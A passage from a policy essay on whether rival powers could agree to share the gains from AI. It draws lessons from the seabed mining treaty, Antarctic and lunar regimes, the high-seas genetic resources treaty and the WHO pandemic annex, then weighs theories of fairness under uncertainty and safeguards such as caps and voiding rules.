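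The two stages could also suit both sides because they differed in how soon they needed money. A company that had borrowed heavily wanted its money back soon, and until it had recovered its investment, it would pay only about $38 million in profit share in a good year. An authority set up to last indefinitely could wait for the higher rates in the second stage.

A computer model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology helped the negotiators compare proposals. In *The computer as mediator* (1982), Sebenius observes that a model both sides trust gives them a neutral way to test ideas and lets them change position without appearing to give in. But the model could not settle how much of a company's profit to attribute to mining, so the parties had to bargain over it. Most of the profit might come from refining the nickel on land, where the Authority had no right to tax it. The chairman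 of the negotiating group had suggested attributing 40% to mining, and the 1981 draft set a minimum of 25%. Two governments that wanted to share the profits from AI would face the same problem with a company that also sold advertising and office software.

### Why the industrial states refused

Negotiators had hoped to finish in 1981. On 2 March, the new Reagan administration said the United States was not ready to conclude the convention, and five days later it dismissed its acting chief negotiator. In 1982, President Reagan said the United States would not sign, because of Part XI. Britain, West Germany and Italy also rejected the text that year. *Making Rules for Governing Global Commons* (Bräuninger and König, 2000) reports that the countries that rejected it produced more than 60% of the world's output.

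The payments do not seem to have been the main obstacle. Richardson, who led the American delegation until 1980, thought they were no worse than most tax systems. In its history of the dispute, the International Seabed Authority (2022) mainly blames philosophical and ideological disagreements about what kind of system Part XI should create. This fits Sebenius's observation in 1982 that a model may be irrelevant when the negotiators' basic values clash.

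Bräuninger and König's more specific explanation is that governments cared about who would control later decisions. They used the positions of 149 states on six mining policies to estimate what each state could expect under different voting rules. The results help explain why the main industrial countries opposed the 1982 rules, which did not give investors and consumers group vetoes. The convention left many policies for the Authority to decide later, so a state that liked the payments could still fear what a majority would do next.

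Refusing the treaty also meant giving up little, because the United States and West Germany had both passed their own seabed mining laws in 1980. Richardson had told an audience in 1978 that mining "can and will go forward with or without such a treaty". Over the following three years, he counted 120 significant changes to the draft that made it more acceptable to Western industrial countries, and 15 that went against them. Broadus and Hoagland (1984) point out that what firms and states do can shape international law as much as treaties can, which gave the countries with the technology another source of leverage.

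### What the 1994 Agreement removed

In 1989 the developing countries signalled that they would renegotiate. In 1994 the UN adopted a new agreement on Part XI, and the agreement prevails wherever it conflicts with Part XI. The table draws on the United Nations' *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994).

| Subject | 1982 Convention | 1994 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The Enterprise | Member states finance its first mine | No state has to finance it, and it must start with joint ventures |
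| Technology | Companies can have to sell it to the Enterprise | The Enterprise buys on the open market, and the Authority can only ask for cooperation |
| Production | A ceiling tied to nickel consumption | No ceiling, but limits on subsidies |
| Payments | A detailed schedule of royalties and profit shares | General principles, with rates in the range of similar mines on land |
| Voting | Large majorities, or consensus on the most sensitive questions | Two-thirds, unless a majority of any one interest group objects |
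| Review | A special conference 15 years after mining begins | No special conference, and changes follow the ordinary amendment rules |

The main consumers of the metals, the main investors and the main exporters each have four seats on the Authority's 36-member council. Under the new voting rule, any three countries within one of these groups can block a decision. The Agreement also reserved one of the consumers' seats for the state with the largest economy on the day the convention took effect, which was the United States.

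The Agreement replaced almost all of the payment schedule that negotiators had worked so hard on with the principles that the system should be simple and fair, and that later changes to it can apply to an existing contract only if the company chooses. Almost three decades later, the International Seabed Authority (2022) was still comparing a fixed royalty, a two-stage royalty, and a royalty combined with a share of profits.

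Some of the original deal survived. The Agreement reaffirms that the seabed is the common heritage of mankind, keeps the reserved sites, and promises help for developing countries that lose export income to seabed mining. But the money for that help can come only from voluntary contributions and payments by miners, after the Authority has covered its administrative costs. The protection of the reserved sites is weaker too. The company that found a site has the first right to a joint venture there, and it can apply for the site itself if the Enterprise has not applied within 15 years.

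The terms were renegotiated after commercial mining had become a more distant prospect. The Agreement itself mentions a "prolonged delay in commercial deep seabed mining", as well as political and economic changes, including a turn towards markets. This timing does not fit the usual theory of renegotiation, in which a winner demands better terms as its prize comes within reach. The countries that had refused to join were still free to mine, so their absence threatened the system even though nobody was making money from seabed mining.

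The United Nations General Assembly adopted the *Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* in 1994 by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions. Most other industrial countries then joined. The United States signed the Agreement that year, but the Senate never consented to it. Developing countries therefore gave up much of what they had won without securing the member they most needed.

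### American licences outside the system

The United States still had its 1980 law, passed in expectation of a treaty. That law set up a trust fund for money that American miners might later have to share internationally, but the tax meant to fill it lapsed in 1990, before anyone began commercial mining. In 2012 the Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Can Mine the Deep Seabed Without Joining the U.N. Convention* argued that every nation is free to mine the high seas, whichever treaties it has joined. The opposing view is that the common-heritage principle now binds non-members too.

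In April 2025 President Trump ordered his government to speed up licences for mining in international waters. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through its American subsidiary within days. It had explored the Pacific for years under contracts with the Authority sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, on sites from the half reserved to help developing countries. That work helped prepare the company to seek a licence outside the Authority's system.

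By December 2026 the United States was close to issuing its first licence of this kind under the new policy:

- In June a second applicant, Deep Sea Minerals, said that the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had found its application in "substantial compliance", as Schuler (2026) reports in *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*.
- On 30 September two conservation groups sued NOAA for certifying The Metals Company's exploration application without releasing the relevant documents. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) calls it the first such certification since Trump took office.
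- On 9 November the company said it expected a decision by mid-December on both exploration and commercial mining, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

The common-heritage rules do not apply to the exploration leases that the government awarded in November. The leases cover 31.5 million acres of American federal waters, for which a company bid $6 million (Tomassoni, 2026, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*).

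The Authority had not approved any commercial mining as of February 2026, according to Greenpeace (2026), which campaigns against the industry. Its council has said that nobody should mine commercially until it finishes the rules. A company with an American permit would not have to wait, and the American government would not owe the Authority anything. Nobody yet knows whether such a mine would make money, or whether other countries would accept its metal. But the main motive for leaving has changed since 1982. *US Administration Targets Deepsea Mining Permits* (Edstrom, 2026) describes the plan as part of an effort to secure critical raw materials, so the American government may want the metals for more than profit.

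### Antarctica's frozen claims

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 is still in force. Seven of its twelve original signatories claimed parts of the continent, and the claims of Argentina, Chile and Britain overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union made no claims but reserved the right to make them later. The treaty neither recognises the existing claims nor cancels them. It bars new claims while it is in force, and nothing anyone does during that time can strengthen or weaken an existing one. It also bans military bases and lets the parties inspect each other's stations.

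Countries knew less about who would gain from Antarctica than about who would gain from the seabed. The claimants knew which land they wanted, but nobody knew whether it held anything worth extracting or whose claim would prevail. The Antarctic Treaty postponed the question of how to divide any minerals. Once it had been in force for 30 years, any of its leading members could call for a review. They could do so from 1991, but none did.

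In 1988 the parties to the Antarctic Treaty adopted a convention that would have allowed mining under strict conditions. Australia and France turned against it the following year, and it never took effect. In 1991 the parties signed a protocol on environmental protection that bans all mineral activity except scientific research. It came into force in 1998 and still applied in 2026.

The ban has no expiry date, though people often say it expires in 2048. Until then, changing it requires the agreement of every member with voting rights. From 2048, any of those members can call a review conference. Ending the ban would still require three-quarters of the voting members to ratify the change, including all 26 that had votes in 1991, and binding rules on mining would have to be in place. The parties also agreed to a way out, which the United States had pressed for. If a review conference approves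 a change and it has not taken effect within three years, a country can leave the protocol by giving two years' notice.

A ban is easier to maintain than a division of profits, because nobody has to hand anything over. Countries have also given up little by keeping this one, since ice covers almost all of Antarctica and companies can get the same minerals elsewhere for less. The treaty shows that rivals can agree not to compete for something of uncertain value, but it provides little evidence about whether they would keep that agreement after one of them found a very valuable deposit.

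### The Moon Agreement

The Moon Agreement of 1979 applied the common-heritage principle to the Moon and the other bodies of the solar system. Its members promised to set up a system for managing and sharing the resources of these bodies when exploitation "is about to become feasible". Members would give special consideration to developing countries and to the countries that had done the exploring.

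The trigger for this term is awkward because, by the time mining is about to become feasible, everyone will know which countries can do it, and those countries will have little reason to accept generous terms. An agreement that fixed the shares in 1979 could have taken advantage of any uncertainty about who would be able to mine. There may not have been much, since only the United States had landed people on the Moon and only the Soviet Union had matched its robotic missions.

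Neither country joined, and neither did China. Saudi Arabia withdrew in 2024, leaving 17 members. In 2015 the United States passed a law that lets its citizens own the resources they extract in space, and Luxembourg and other countries have since passed similar laws. More than 50 countries have signed the Artemis Accords, American-led principles under which extracting resources does not amount to claiming territory. In 2026 the Moon Agreement was still in force for its members, but none of them had the means to mine the Moon.

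### Genes from the high seas

Marine organisms contain genes and chemicals that may be useful in medicine or industry. Some of these organisms live beyond any country's waters, where the 1982 Convention has no specific rule for sharing what companies make from them. Negotiations on a new treaty began in September 2018. *New Law for the High Seas* (2022) quotes the UN mandate, which listed marine genetic resources alongside protected areas, environmental assessments and technology transfer.

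States adopted the treaty in June 2023, and it came into force on 17 January 2026. The United States has signed but not ratified it. Nobody knows which organism will lead to a profitable drug, but a few rich countries have most of the ships and laboratories needed to find it. The uncertainty was again mainly about how much there would be to share.

The treaty first requires developed members to pay into a fund, whether or not anyone has found anything. Each owes an extra 50% of its regular contribution to the treaty's budget, so a country that contributes $1 million pays another $500,000. The members then decide how to share money from any discoveries. They could choose payments at set milestones, a percentage of sales, or a fee based on how much a country uses the resources. A country that dislikes the decision can delay applying it to itself for up to four years.

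The early payments to poorer members do not depend on later goodwill. But they are small, and the treaty, much like the Moon Agreement, leaves the valuable part to be settled later. An AI treaty could also set a modest fixed payment now and leave the formula for sharing gains until later, but the formula would be hardest to agree on if one side had pulled ahead by then.

### Pathogens in exchange for vaccines

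The World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement, adopted in May 2025, covers both samples of new diseases and the vaccines made from them. The country where a disease appears has the first samples, while countries with drug companies can turn them into vaccines. The parties know where most vaccine factories are, but not where the next outbreak will start.

Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO rapid access to 20% of the vaccines, tests and treatments they make during a pandemic. They would donate at least half of that and sell the rest at affordable prices. The details are left to an annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing", and countries cannot join the agreement until that annex is complete.

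The WHO Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) was still unfinished in December 2026. In May the member states had given themselves another year to complete it. In July the African countries and the European Union presented rival designs, which Buder (2026) describes in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*. Both included binding contracts, but they differed on who would hold the samples and data and when a company's duty to share would begin. More than 80 states had already proposed standard contracts, while others preferred to set minimum requirements and let the WHO negotiate with each manufacturer.

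*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that talks in September ended without consensus and that some delegations saw no reason to hurry given the stakes. But one of the agreement's original negotiators warned that the delay could make the process lose momentum (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026). The target for finishing the annex is now May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). If a pandemic began before then, the countries with the factories would know exactly what they would give up by promising to share.

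Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, argues that control over pathogen samples gives countries little leverage to enforce benefit-sharing, because a manufacturer can often get the same pathogen elsewhere and it is hard to prove which sample it used. Governments have more power when a company asks for permission to sell its product. Countries that wanted a share of the gains from AI could likewise require companies to share them before selling in their markets. They would not have to prove whose data or research had gone into a model. This would work against a company that needed foreign customers, but not against a state that used its AI mainly for its own defence.

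### How much the record can tell AI rivals

In most of these cases the likely leaders could identify themselves, and they gave away little.

| Resource | Could the likely leaders tell who they were? | Was it profitable by 2026? | What the leaders did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-sea metals | Mostly | Not yet | Most joined after the terms changed, but the United States stayed out |
| Antarctic minerals | Only partly | No | Agreed to a ban and kept it |
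| Lunar resources | Yes | Not yet | Stayed out |
| Marine genes | Mostly | For a few products | Some joined, with the main formula still to come |
| Pandemic vaccines | Yes, apart from where an outbreak would start | Yes, in a pandemic | Still negotiating |

The Antarctic agreement, made when countries knew least about who would gain, has been the most durable. It may have lasted because it was signed early, or more simply because nobody had found anything there worth breaking it for. Jaeckel, Ardron and Gjerde (2016) described the common-heritage principle as largely untested, and it still was ten years later. None of these treaties combines real uncertainty about who would win with a resource that later became enormously valuable, so they cannot show whether an agreement to share the gains from AI would survive if those gains became enormous.

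AI is also developing far faster than seabed mining. The first seabed conference took nine years, governments revised its treaty 12 years later, and nobody had opened a commercial mine 59 years after Pardo's speech. If governments negotiated an AI agreement as slowly as they did the Law of the Sea, they would probably finish long after the leader was known.

Unlike the leading AI models, the nodules had no owner, so governments could promise a share of them without taking anyone's property. Companies and their shareholders own the models, and a government would have to tax or buy whatever it promised to a rival. The companies could also sign an agreement themselves. They may be better placed to do so than the mining firms were, because an AI company that leads one year has often lost its lead by the next, while American mining firms had good reason to think they were ahead.

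The greatest difference between the seabed treaty and an agreement on AI is military. A country that stayed out of the seabed treaty might earn more from nickel, but it could not use the nickel to disarm the treaty's members. Those members kept their armies, markets and votes, so the worst they faced was a smaller income. The loser of an AI race might keep none of these, so it would need its share of the gains more and have less power to claim it. American officials who expect to lead in AI have the same reason to refuse an agreement as their predecessors had in 1982, unless they think there is a real chance they are wrong.

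## Whether terms agreed under uncertainty are fair

Suppose that the United States and China sign an early agreement to split the gains from AI evenly, and the United States then wins. Many Americans will call it unfair to send half of the gains to the country that lost. If the agreement had given the loser only 5%, many Chinese would have called that unfair. A defender of the agreement could give both groups the same answer:

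1. Each party agreed to the terms.
2. When they agreed, neither party knew whether it would win or lose.
3. A party that doesn't know its position can't slant the terms in its own favour, so the terms favour no one.
4. Whoever does badly under the terms therefore has no complaint.

The argument works well for the two farmers who agree in spring to share their harvests, because each farmer decides only for himself and has the same chance of a good summer. In an AI race, governments sign for other people and already know a lot about their own chances of leading.

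### Three kinds of veil

The economist John Harsanyi imagined an observer who must choose how to organise society and has an equal chance of turning out to be any person in it. An observer who maximises expected utility would choose the arrangement with the highest average utility.

The philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance". They know general facts about psychology, economics and politics, but not their own characteristics, values or social circumstances, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains. They also don't know the odds of being any particular person, and Rawls argued that they would choose the principles that were best for the worst-off.

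Harsanyi's observer and Rawls's parties can disagree. Suppose one arrangement gives two powers 9,000 and 400 units, and another gives them 1,000 and 500. With logarithmic utility, the observer would choose the first, because its average utility is higher (3.28 against 2.85). Rawls's parties would choose the second, because the poorer power gets 100 units more. Philosophers still argue about whether to assume equal odds. In *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, Weithman (2025) disputes Lara Buchak's defence of a form of utilitarianism that depends on a version of this assumption.

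James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked the more practical question, in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), of when real people, who know who they are, would agree on rules for making decisions together. Their answer relies on what economists call a veil of uncertainty. According to a passage quoted in Utopia, You Are Standing in It's *George Stigler explains John Rawls’ veil of ignorance*, a person can't predict whether he will be on the winning or losing side of any later decision. He assumes he will sometimes be on each, so he gains nothing by voting for rules that favour one group.

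This is the only one of the three veils that negotiators could actually be behind. But it depends on a long series of decisions in which wins and losses roughly even out. A race for a decisive strategic advantage happens only once, so the loser can't expect to make up the loss later.

The veil also fails if a party can predict its own position. In "A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions," a chapter of the same book available on Econlib, Buchanan and Tullock note that a person who reasonably expects to be dictator expects no harm from dictatorship. A government that is nearly certain of winning the AI race has just as little reason to want limits on the winner.

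### What an 80% chance does to the terms

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes the veil of ignorance over an AI deal as partial. The more equally ignorant the parties are, the closer their agreement should come to what is best for everyone. Once they know their positions, the terms depend more on what each could get without the other.

The effect is large even before anyone has won. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of winning in the two-power example. The table shows four agreements that both powers would prefer to racing, and the average of the two powers' utilities under each, which Harsanyi's observer would want to maximise.

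| Terms | United States | China | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 10,000 or 1 | 1 or 10,000 | 2.00 |
| China keeps only what it has today | 9,990 | 10 | 2.50 |
| Divide by the odds | 8,000 | 2,000 | 3.60 |
| Divide the surplus evenly | 5,790 | 4,210 | 3.69 |
| Divide everything evenly | 5,000 | 5,000 | 3.70 |

If the United States offered China 10 units and refused to negotiate, China would do better to accept, because a guaranteed 10 units gives it a utility of 1, while the race gives it an expected utility of only 0.8. Both powers would have agreed without knowing who was going to win, yet China would end up with a thousandth of the total and have an obvious complaint. Agreement under uncertainty therefore shows that a deal is better for the parties than no deal, but not that it divides the gains fairly.

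An American negotiator might reply that the United States earned its better odds through research and investment. This argument is more convincing for a company than for a country, whose odds also depend on its size, its allies and where the chip factories happen to be.

The last column also treats each country as one person. An observer with an equal chance of being any *citizen* of the two countries would want everyone to get the same amount, assuming logarithmic utility and that each country shared its gains equally among its people. China has about 1.4 billion people and the United States about 340 million, so China would receive about four-fifths of the total, the reverse of a division by the odds. No American government would accept this, but it shows how far a bargain between two governments can be from an impartial choice.

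### Governments that sign for other people

Citizens of the same country may want different things from a deal. An American with linear utility who believes that the United States has an 80% chance of winning values the race at 8,000 units and would refuse an even split. Most of that person's neighbours may be risk-averse and welcome the insurance, but the government has to choose one policy for all of them. A permanent agreement would also bind later generations, who cannot consent to it beforehand.

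Buchanan and Tullock thought that only a unanimity rule could guarantee that collective decisions never harmed anyone against their will. They also thought that unanimity was hopeless in a large group, because each member could hold out for most of the benefit. People would therefore accept a lower threshold for most decisions, but they would want near-unanimity for decisions that could take away their basic rights or property, because the possible losses are so large. Dividing most of the world's future wealth is surely one of those decisions.

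Two governments can't get near-unanimous consent from 1.7 billion people. The United States could require a vote in Congress, which would at least bring objections into the open, but the Chinese public has no comparable way to block a treaty. A more realistic safeguard is to agree only to terms that few people on either side would reject. Most people who dislike a guaranteed half might still accept a promise that their country would never be ruined.

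### Countries outside the race

About four in five people live outside the United States and China, and most of their governments have almost no chance of leading in AI. An agreement to share the gains works as insurance when each party promises some of its gains if it wins in exchange for a share if it loses. These governments have almost nothing to offer in that exchange.

Suppose a third country in the two-power example has a 1% chance of winning and would otherwise fall to 1 unit. Dividing the gains in proportion to the odds would give it 100 units. But its certainty equivalent is only 10^0.04, or about 1.1 units, so it would have to accept almost any offer. If it had no chance of winning, the leaders could leave it out of their agreement without losing any of the insurance.

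Outsiders might still benefit if the agreement slowed the race and made a catastrophe less likely. They might also gain from having a second strong power to turn to. But these benefits are side effects, and the leaders could take them away by cooperating too closely.

At present, rivalry gives the leading AI states a reason to be generous to other countries. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) lists what a leading state might want in return for sharing AI with poorer countries: new markets for its companies, help in enforcing export controls, and support for its preferred safety rules. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) compares this competition for influence to foreign aid. If Washington and Beijing guaranteed each other half of the gains, each would have less to fear from losing a partner to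 the other, and so less reason to offer that partner anything.

Dennis and colleagues warn that a powerful state could use access to AI to pressure a weaker one into policies against its interests. Wiaterek and Snoeij think sharing is likely to reinforce the power of the United States and China unless other countries bargain for it on their own terms. They suggest India could lead this bargaining because it was OpenAI's second-largest market in 2025. A country that supplies essential parts for AI chips would also have bargaining power. Most poor countries have neither a large market nor essential parts to supply, so they would need to negotiate as a group to have similar power.

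The two leaders would lose little by including everyone else. If they set aside a tenth of the prize for other countries and split the rest evenly, each would get 4,500 units instead of 5,000. Each leader's utility would fall only from 3.70 to 3.65, still far above the 2 points that an even race offers. But the leaders would gain nothing from this part of the deal, so they would include it only for moral reasons or under pressure from the countries they had left out. Dennis and colleagues recommend giving low- and middle-income countries a place in decisions about AI governance generally, not only in talks about sharing AI's benefits.

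### A fair chance or a fair result

Even if everyone had consented to an agreement, people could still disagree about whether to judge it by the chances it gave or by its results. The best-known example comes from Diamond's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967). *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey, 2009) uses a version in which Ann and Bob both want a prize that only one can have. Whoever gets it has a utility of 4, and the other has 0. We could give it to Ann or toss a coin.

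| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Give the prize to Ann | Ann 4, Bob 0 | Ann 4, Bob 0 |
| Toss a coin | Ann 4, Bob 0 | Ann 0, Bob 4 |

A utilitarian who only adds up utilities sees no difference between the two options, since the total is always 4. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives Bob a fair chance, which is an ex ante view of fairness. On an ex post view, the options are equally bad, because one person ends up with everything either way. The philosopher John Broome tried to reconcile Diamond's intuition with utilitarianism. If it matters to Bob that he had a fair chance, then losing after a coin toss is better for him than losing without one, and the 0 in the second row should be a little higher.

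As in the two-power example, the winner has a utility of 4 and the loser 0. A race at even odds gives both countries the same chance of winning, so on a purely ex ante view it is already fair. The case for sharing must therefore be either that both sides dislike the risk or that the result of the race would be too unequal.

Fleurbaey (2010) gives a good reason not to rely on the ex ante view alone. Suppose climate change will either help cold regions and hurt hot ones, or do the opposite. Either way, the world ends up far more unequal and worse off. But if everyone is as likely to gain as to lose, no one's expected utility has to fall, and someone who looked only at chances would call the change harmless. Fleurbaey objects that a policy can't be harmless if all its possible results are bad.

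His alternative is to judge each result by its "equally distributed equivalent", the level of well-being that would be just as good if everyone had it, and then to average over the possible results. One simple way to calculate this level is to average the square roots of people's utilities and square the answer. For utilities of 4 and 0, it gives ((2 + 0)/2)² = 1. By this measure, an even AI race is worth 1 point, an agreement that gives the loser 5% is worth 3.31, and an even split is worth 3.70. The 5% floor therefore achieves about 85% of the improvement that an even split would, even when we count inequality as bad in itself. Like the earlier figures for this floor, the result depends on utility being logarithmic.

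Ronald Dworkin distinguished "option luck", the result of a risk that someone should have anticipated and could have declined, from "brute luck", which doesn't result from such a risk. *Egalitarianism, option luck* cites his example of smokers, who might count as having lost a gamble if they fall ill. Dworkin accepted that the distinction may be a matter of degree. An AI company that enters the race and loses has mostly had bad option luck, while a farmer in a country with no AI labs has had bad brute luck.

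Dworkin asked what insurance people would have bought against some kinds of brute luck if they had all faced the same risk and had the same money to spend. The state could then tax and compensate people as if they had bought that policy. This idea gives outsiders a claim that does not depend on having anything to trade. People who had an equal chance of being born anywhere would presumably have insured against being born far from the leading AI companies. They might not have insured fully, because very high premiums would leave people little reason to develop AI. But since no leading country has signed such a policy, the idea can only be used to argue for a tax or treaty.

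### What people choose before and after a lottery

*When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2020) retells a story from the economist Mark Machina. A mother has one treat that she can't divide between her children, so she tosses a coin and Abby wins. Her brother Ben points out that their mother prefers tossing a coin to choosing a child, and asks her to toss it again. She tells him, "sorry kid, you had your chance."

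The claim that a loser has no complaint relies on people thinking like this mother, and many don't. Andreoni and colleagues ran experiments with 702 participants at the University of California, San Diego. In each task, 20 lottery tickets were split between two poor Kenyan families, and the family with the winning ticket received $10. A computer had already divided ten of the tickets, usually unevenly, and the participant divided the other ten.

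When the computer gave all its tickets to family A, most participants evened the odds by giving all of theirs to family B. In some rounds, the experimenters later told participants whether the winning ticket was one of the ten they had divided. If it was, family A could no longer win under that division, and participants unexpectedly got to divide those ten tickets again.

Participants most often equalised the overall odds at first and then switched to five tickets for each family, which happened in 44.3% of cases. Each decision looks fair when they make it, but together the two decisions give family A a 75% overall chance of winning, 50% from the computer's tickets and 25% from the participant's. Participants equalised the overall odds and kept to that choice in only 17.2% of cases.

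People might switch because of a momentary temptation they would rather resist. To test this, the experimenters let another 72 participants give up the chance to revise in advance. They chose to give it up 40.6% of the time and to keep it 30.2% of the time, and otherwise said they didn't care. This is weak evidence that many people wanted to bind themselves, because the wish to give it up was strongest when participants had already given each family five tickets and so had little reason to revise. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that people most often apply a simple rule of equal treatment to whatever is still undecided, and see nothing inconsistent in doing so.

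*Just Luck* (Cappelen, Konow and colleagues, 2013) reports an earlier experiment on how people judge the results of risk-taking. Many participants cared only about whether everyone had started with the same opportunities, but here too most favoured some redistribution once the results were known. This was true both of people with money at stake and of impartial spectators.

These results suggest that an AI agreement is more likely to last if it looks fair after the race as well as before it. Two governments could defend a 95–5 division as a fair gamble when they signed, but much of the world might stop seeing it that way once one of them had lost. An even split would be easier to defend at both times.

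The winner's citizens may be less generous than the participants in San Diego, who were giving away someone else's $10. They may also believe that their country won through hard work. Many of Cappelen and colleagues' participants distinguished inequalities due to luck from those due to people's choices, so a winner that convinced the public it had earned its lead might face less pressure to share.

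### Signing before anyone understands the stakes

A party that loses a fair bet may regret it without having made a mistake, but it has a better complaint if it didn't understand the bet. The main worry about early deals in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* is that people may make enormously important decisions before they are wise enough to make them. Most societies stop children from taking on debt or signing long-term employment contracts because children may not appreciate what they are giving up.

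The paper's historical example is Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about stock markets, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums. Although everyone started with an equal share, a small group of insiders ended up with much of the wealth.

Poor countries could make the same mistake with AI. Suppose a treaty gives a country 0.1% of all future AI profits, and its government, short of money, sells the claim for $1 billion. If profits later reach $10 trillion a year, the country will lose $10 billion a year. It may have no way to earn the money back if AI has also made its workers' labour less valuable.

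Great powers have more experts, but they could still misjudge what matters. Two governments might carefully divide the profits and territory on Earth but leave space, which has nearly all of the energy and raw materials, to whoever gets there first. They might also write today's moral mistakes into an agreement that later generations could not change.

Waiting has the same problem if one side is going to win everything, because the winner could lock in its own choices with nobody strong enough to stop it. The worry about acting too early is therefore a weak objection to an agreement that keeps both sides secure and leaves most decisions open, though a much stronger one to a permanent, detailed plan for using all future resources.

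### Caps, voiding rules and tests of understanding

The simplest protection is a cap on how much anyone can sign away. The paper suggests letting individuals stake no more than, say, 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. Under such a rule, a Russian who sold too early would have kept at least 90% of their voucher.

In the two-power example, capping the share that the winner hands over at 10% would preserve most of the benefit of an even split. The powers would end up with 9,000 and 1,000 units. At even odds, each would have an expected utility of 3.48 beforehand, enough to achieve 87% of the gain from an even split. But the cap would rule out the 40% share needed in Tan's model to stop two parties from rushing to deploy AI. Governments would have to decide whether they were more worried about agreeing to bad terms or about a dangerous race.

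A riskier option is for the parties to agree to cancel a deal if it later becomes clear that one of them seriously misjudged the terms, given what it could have known at the time. These grounds are broader than those courts accept today. The paper suggests that both parties choose an AI model beforehand to decide such cases, since it might be wiser and fairer than a present-day judge. But every winner would have a reason to claim it had misjudged the terms when it only regretted them, and a winner with the most advanced AI might be able to influence that model.

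Suppose there is a 20% chance that the winner wrongly escapes from an even split. If both sides are equally likely to win, each side's certainty equivalent falls from 5,000 units to about 2,290. If the parties agree that a voided deal leaves the loser with a 5% floor instead of nothing, it falls only to about 4,240. A voiding rule is therefore much safer if it lets the parties correct the terms without removing the loser's basic protection.

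Tests of understanding are the hardest to apply. Under the test described in the paper, people could make a deal only if they showed that they understood it. The paper acknowledges that people would disagree about where to set the standard, as they do over euthanasia and organ donation. A strict test might have stopped many Russians from selling their vouchers. It could also stop poorly informed people from buying insurance they badly needed.

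Before ratifying a treaty, governments could publish the draft terms, pay for independent estimates of what each side might be giving up, and wait a fixed period. They could do this without letting an outside body decide whether they were wise enough to sign, which neither superpower would accept. If a poor country were thinking of selling its share, richer countries could pay for its advisers, who should not work for the buyer. A wait of a few months would give people time to find mistakes, but a wait of several years might reveal the winner before anyone had committed.
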